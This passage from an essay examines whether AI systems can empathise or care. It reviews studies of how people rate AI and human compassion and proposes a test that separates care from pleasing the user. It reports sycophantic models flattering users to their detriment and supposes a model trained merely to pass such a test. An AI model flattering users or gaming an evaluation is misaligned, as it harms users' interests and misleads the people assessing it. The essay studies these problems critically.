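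This concession narrows the dispute. Inzlicht and colleagues' argument doesn't require the AI to feel anything, but its empathy will be useful over time only if the AI is sensitive to more than how the user feels at that moment. Montemayor and colleagues think that only a being with emotions could provide what patients need. Neither argument shows that this kind of sensitivity requires emotion, though the two normally develop together in people.

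### Empathising with a chatbot

The opposite question is whether people can empathise with chatbots. Currie (2026) argues in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* that they can't, on any of three standard accounts of empathy. Her paper shows how much depends on which account we choose.

Some accounts of empathy make feeling central: an empathiser feels something like what the other person feels, or responds emotionally to it. The philosopher Olivia Bailey's version requires an emotional response and then an effort to make sense of the other person's emotion. Currie argues that ChatGPT has no emotions for us to share or make sense of. L. A. Paul describes empathising as understanding what someone values in the particular way they value it, while cognitive accounts describe it as grasping someone's beliefs and aims. Currie thinks ChatGPT values nothing and has no beliefs or aims.

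Currie applies the feeling-centred account without criticising it. She supports it by quoting the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thought that without an emotional component people would be like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, forever wondering why others feel as they do. But comparing the three accounts suggests a criticism. If we reverse the case and ask whether a chatbot could empathise with Ruth, the feeling-centred account rules it out immediately, because the chatbot would have to feel something. The other two don't, at least not as quickly. A system might work out what her mother's recipes mean to Ruth, and that she would rather be alone tonight, without any feelings of its own. If so, the feeling-centred account rules out AI empathy mainly by definition, and we learn little from it about what such a system could do for her.

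Currie leaves open whether chatbots can empathise with us, but she suggests that something that had never had an emotion might be unable to make sense of emotion concepts, and that ChatGPT only tracks which words tend to occur together. The second claim fits poorly with the experiments on Claude, in which emotion vectors changed with the size of a dose and represented two people's feelings separately. However, Currie writes mainly about GPT-4o, which may differ from Claude. She also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, but acknowledges that its developers may have trained it to say so.

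She helps Daniel on one point when she says that a person can empathise emotionally with someone's grief without ever having grieved. Perhaps some capacity for emotion is enough, even if the emotion doesn't match. That would still exclude a system with no feelings.

### How people rate the replies

Experiments can show how people respond to what AI produces, though they can't settle what empathy is. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. The participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. For each account, they saw one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, rated how compassionate each was from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

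Two groups of five people wrote the human replies. The first were members of the public, whom the researchers selected from ten candidates for writing the most compassionate replies. The second were trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In the two larger experiments, some participants knew who had written each reply and others didn't.

| Human responders | AI's lead in compassion, source hidden | AI's lead, source labelled | AI reply chosen, source hidden | AI reply chosen, source labelled |
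|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the public | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

Labels reduced the AI's lead by more than half but didn't remove it. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones. The volunteers, who normally help people by telephone, did no better than the selected members of the public, so part of the result may reflect how hard it is to comfort a stranger in a few written lines. Ten human writers is also a small sample.

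The participants were judging replies to somebody else. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, participants instead described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from a person or an AI, labelled correctly or incorrectly. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when a reply was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate.

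In nine studies with over 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin, Perry and others later found that people rated the same AI-generated messages as more empathetic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarises the studies, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* adds that some participants would wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately. Participants also thought less of a supposedly human reply if they suspected that AI had helped to write it.

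This supports Perry's claim that people care about the source. It doesn't show that they are right to, since people would probably also judge the same wine differently depending on whether it was labelled expensive or cheap. Unlike wine, though, a message of sympathy is partly a report about its sender, so "I'm so sorry" is false if nobody was sorry, however well it reads.

### Which source people choose

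Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between human and AI replies, whereas in most of these experiments the researchers chose for them. Participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on seven-point scales.

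| Study | Participants | Human deck chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | 57.1% | 0.89 overall |
| 2 | 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3 | 195 students | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

People slightly preferred the human deck, but rated the AI's replies more highly when they chose them. The AI's lead dropped markedly in the third study. In the first two studies, five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, 40 each. The third used replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected from selected writers and crisis volunteers. Better human replies probably account for much of the drop, but half of the situations in the third study were happy ones, where AI tends to have less of an advantage.

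Participants rated only the replies they chose to receive, and they may have chosen the AI and the human for different kinds of situations. Most of the situations were also imaginary. In a fourth study, Wenger and colleagues asked 148 people to describe six events from their own lives, choose who should respond to each, and return later to read replies written for them. The researchers report the same general pattern across the studies.

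People who choose the human deck may want another person to have thought about them, which ratings of a reply's quality don't measure. Similarly, someone can think a shop-bought birthday cake tastes better and still want the one a friend baked.

### Why feeling heard isn't evidence of care

In their last experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked participants how "caring" the replies were, and the AI scored 3.24 against 2.69 for the crisis volunteers. These ratings are easy to misread because the questions covered only the text of a reply, such as whether it expressed emotion or offered comfort. A volunteer who spends her free evenings answering distressed callers has already shown a good deal of concern that these questions couldn't measure.

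Perceived effort is an even clearer case. In Wenger and colleagues' first study, participants rated the AI's replies as taking more effort than the human ones, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, although they knew which replies came from the AI. ChatGPT presumably produced each reply in seconds, while the undergraduates had to think of something to say about 20 different misfortunes twice.

Feeling heard is evidence of care only if people who care produce it more often than people who don't. Suppose friends who care about Ruth make her feel heard in 80 per cent of their conversations, and acquaintances who don't care do so in 20 per cent. Then feeling heard in a conversation should multiply her odds that the other person cares by 80/20, or 4. If she first thought they were equally likely to care or not, she should now think it 80 per cent likely that they do.

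Suppose developers have trained a chatbot to make users feel heard, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it would succeed just as often whether or not it was guided by what is good for Ruth, the factor is 80/80, or 1, and feeling heard gives her no evidence about whether it cares. The feeling is as strong as before, but it is no longer informative because its usual connection with concern has been broken, much as the hole in the thermometer broke the connection between the alcohol and the temperature.

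The experiments with labels also show that people can feel less supported by a message because a label changed what they believed about it, even though the text and whatever had produced it were the same. And people can fail to notice care that they do receive, as teenagers often do.

Feeling heard still has value. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that talking to a chatbot companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that feeling heard was an important part of the explanation. In one of their studies, the reductions continued over a week of daily use.

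Longer use may have different effects. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to go with less emotional dependence. Whatever their assignment, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

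The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't establish whether ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. Neither study followed anyone for longer than a month. Still, a person could leave every conversation feeling better and be worse off by the end of the year, and ratings collected after each conversation wouldn't show the decline.

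### A test that separates care from mimicry

A system guided by what is good for Ruth and one guided only by what pleases her will behave alike when the same reply both helps and pleases her. To tell them apart, we need cases where the reply that pleases her is not the one that helps her.

Suppose Ruth writes, "I can't face the bereavement group tonight. Tell me it's fine to skip it." In one version of the conversation, she has mentioned that she has flu and has never missed a meeting. In the other, she has missed six in a row, always feels better when she goes, and asked last week for help to stop making excuses. She would be equally glad to hear "yes" in both versions, but it would be good for her only in the first.

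We could give a system many pairs like this and calculate

D = P(agrees | agreeing is good for the user) − P(agrees | agreeing is bad for the user)

| How the system decides | Agrees when it is good for her | Agrees when it is bad for her | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what she wants to hear | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always tells her to go | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Follows her good | 100% | 0% | 1 |

A real system would fall in between. If it agreed in 90 per cent of the good cases and 30 per cent of the bad ones, D would be 0.6. A system that always disagreed would score no better than one that always agreed, whereas a count of sycophantic replies would favour the one that always disagreed. We would also have to score how the reply is phrased, because a system that said "no" and ignored how tired she was would have missed something she needed. The accuracy instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues tested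 had roughly this effect.

Users' own ratings would be a poor guide to the right answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The test should therefore use cases where few people would dispute what is good for the user, or ask users for their considered view some weeks later.

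Three refinements would make the test harder to pass by accident. The pairs should vary in wording, so that a system can't succeed by treating phrases like "six in a row" as a signal to disagree. Some should run over many turns with Ruth insisting, since most of the sycophantic failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests came after the first reply. Others should put Ruth's interests in conflict with the company's. If Daniel has offered to come round this evening, the helpful reply may be to tell her to close the app and let him. The same check exposed the manager, whose concern for Ruth lasted only as long as the firm needed her.

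A low score needs further investigation, because a system may want to help but misjudge how. Researchers could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, which answer would be better for a person in Ruth's position. If it can't identify the better answer, the low score reflects a lack of competence. If it reliably identifies the helpful answer but still gives Ruth the pleasing one, that looks much more like mimicry.

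Researchers could also examine the model's activations. Suppose these activations encode that Ruth has been avoiding the group. If changing that encoding makes the model agree with her, its reply depends on what it represents about her situation. This experiment would connect the model's representation of a user with care more directly than any rating of warmth.

### What the test leaves undecided

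On Tronto's account, a high score would be good evidence of attentiveness and competence, and some evidence of responsiveness. It wouldn't show that the system feels anything. Montemayor and colleagues could read the same replies and still say that care was missing, and no further replies would change their minds. The disagreement would be about what to call the behaviour and whether Ruth had a right to something more.

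A high score also wouldn't establish that the system helped Ruth for her own sake. Developers might train a model to pass this test, perhaps because they feared lawsuits, and the result could be a large collection of rules for avoiding harm to users. A high score in unfamiliar situations would make that explanation less likely, since a rule written for bereavement groups won't help with a bad investment. We could always suppose some further motive, as we can with people, but we usually stop wondering about Daniel's motives after enough evenings when he had nothing to gain.

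Sometimes people disagree about what is good for the user. Ruth might decide, after thinking it over, that she would rather grieve alone than attend the group. A researcher who believed in bereavement groups would give a high score to a system that kept sending her back, but Ruth could reasonably complain that it wasn't listening.
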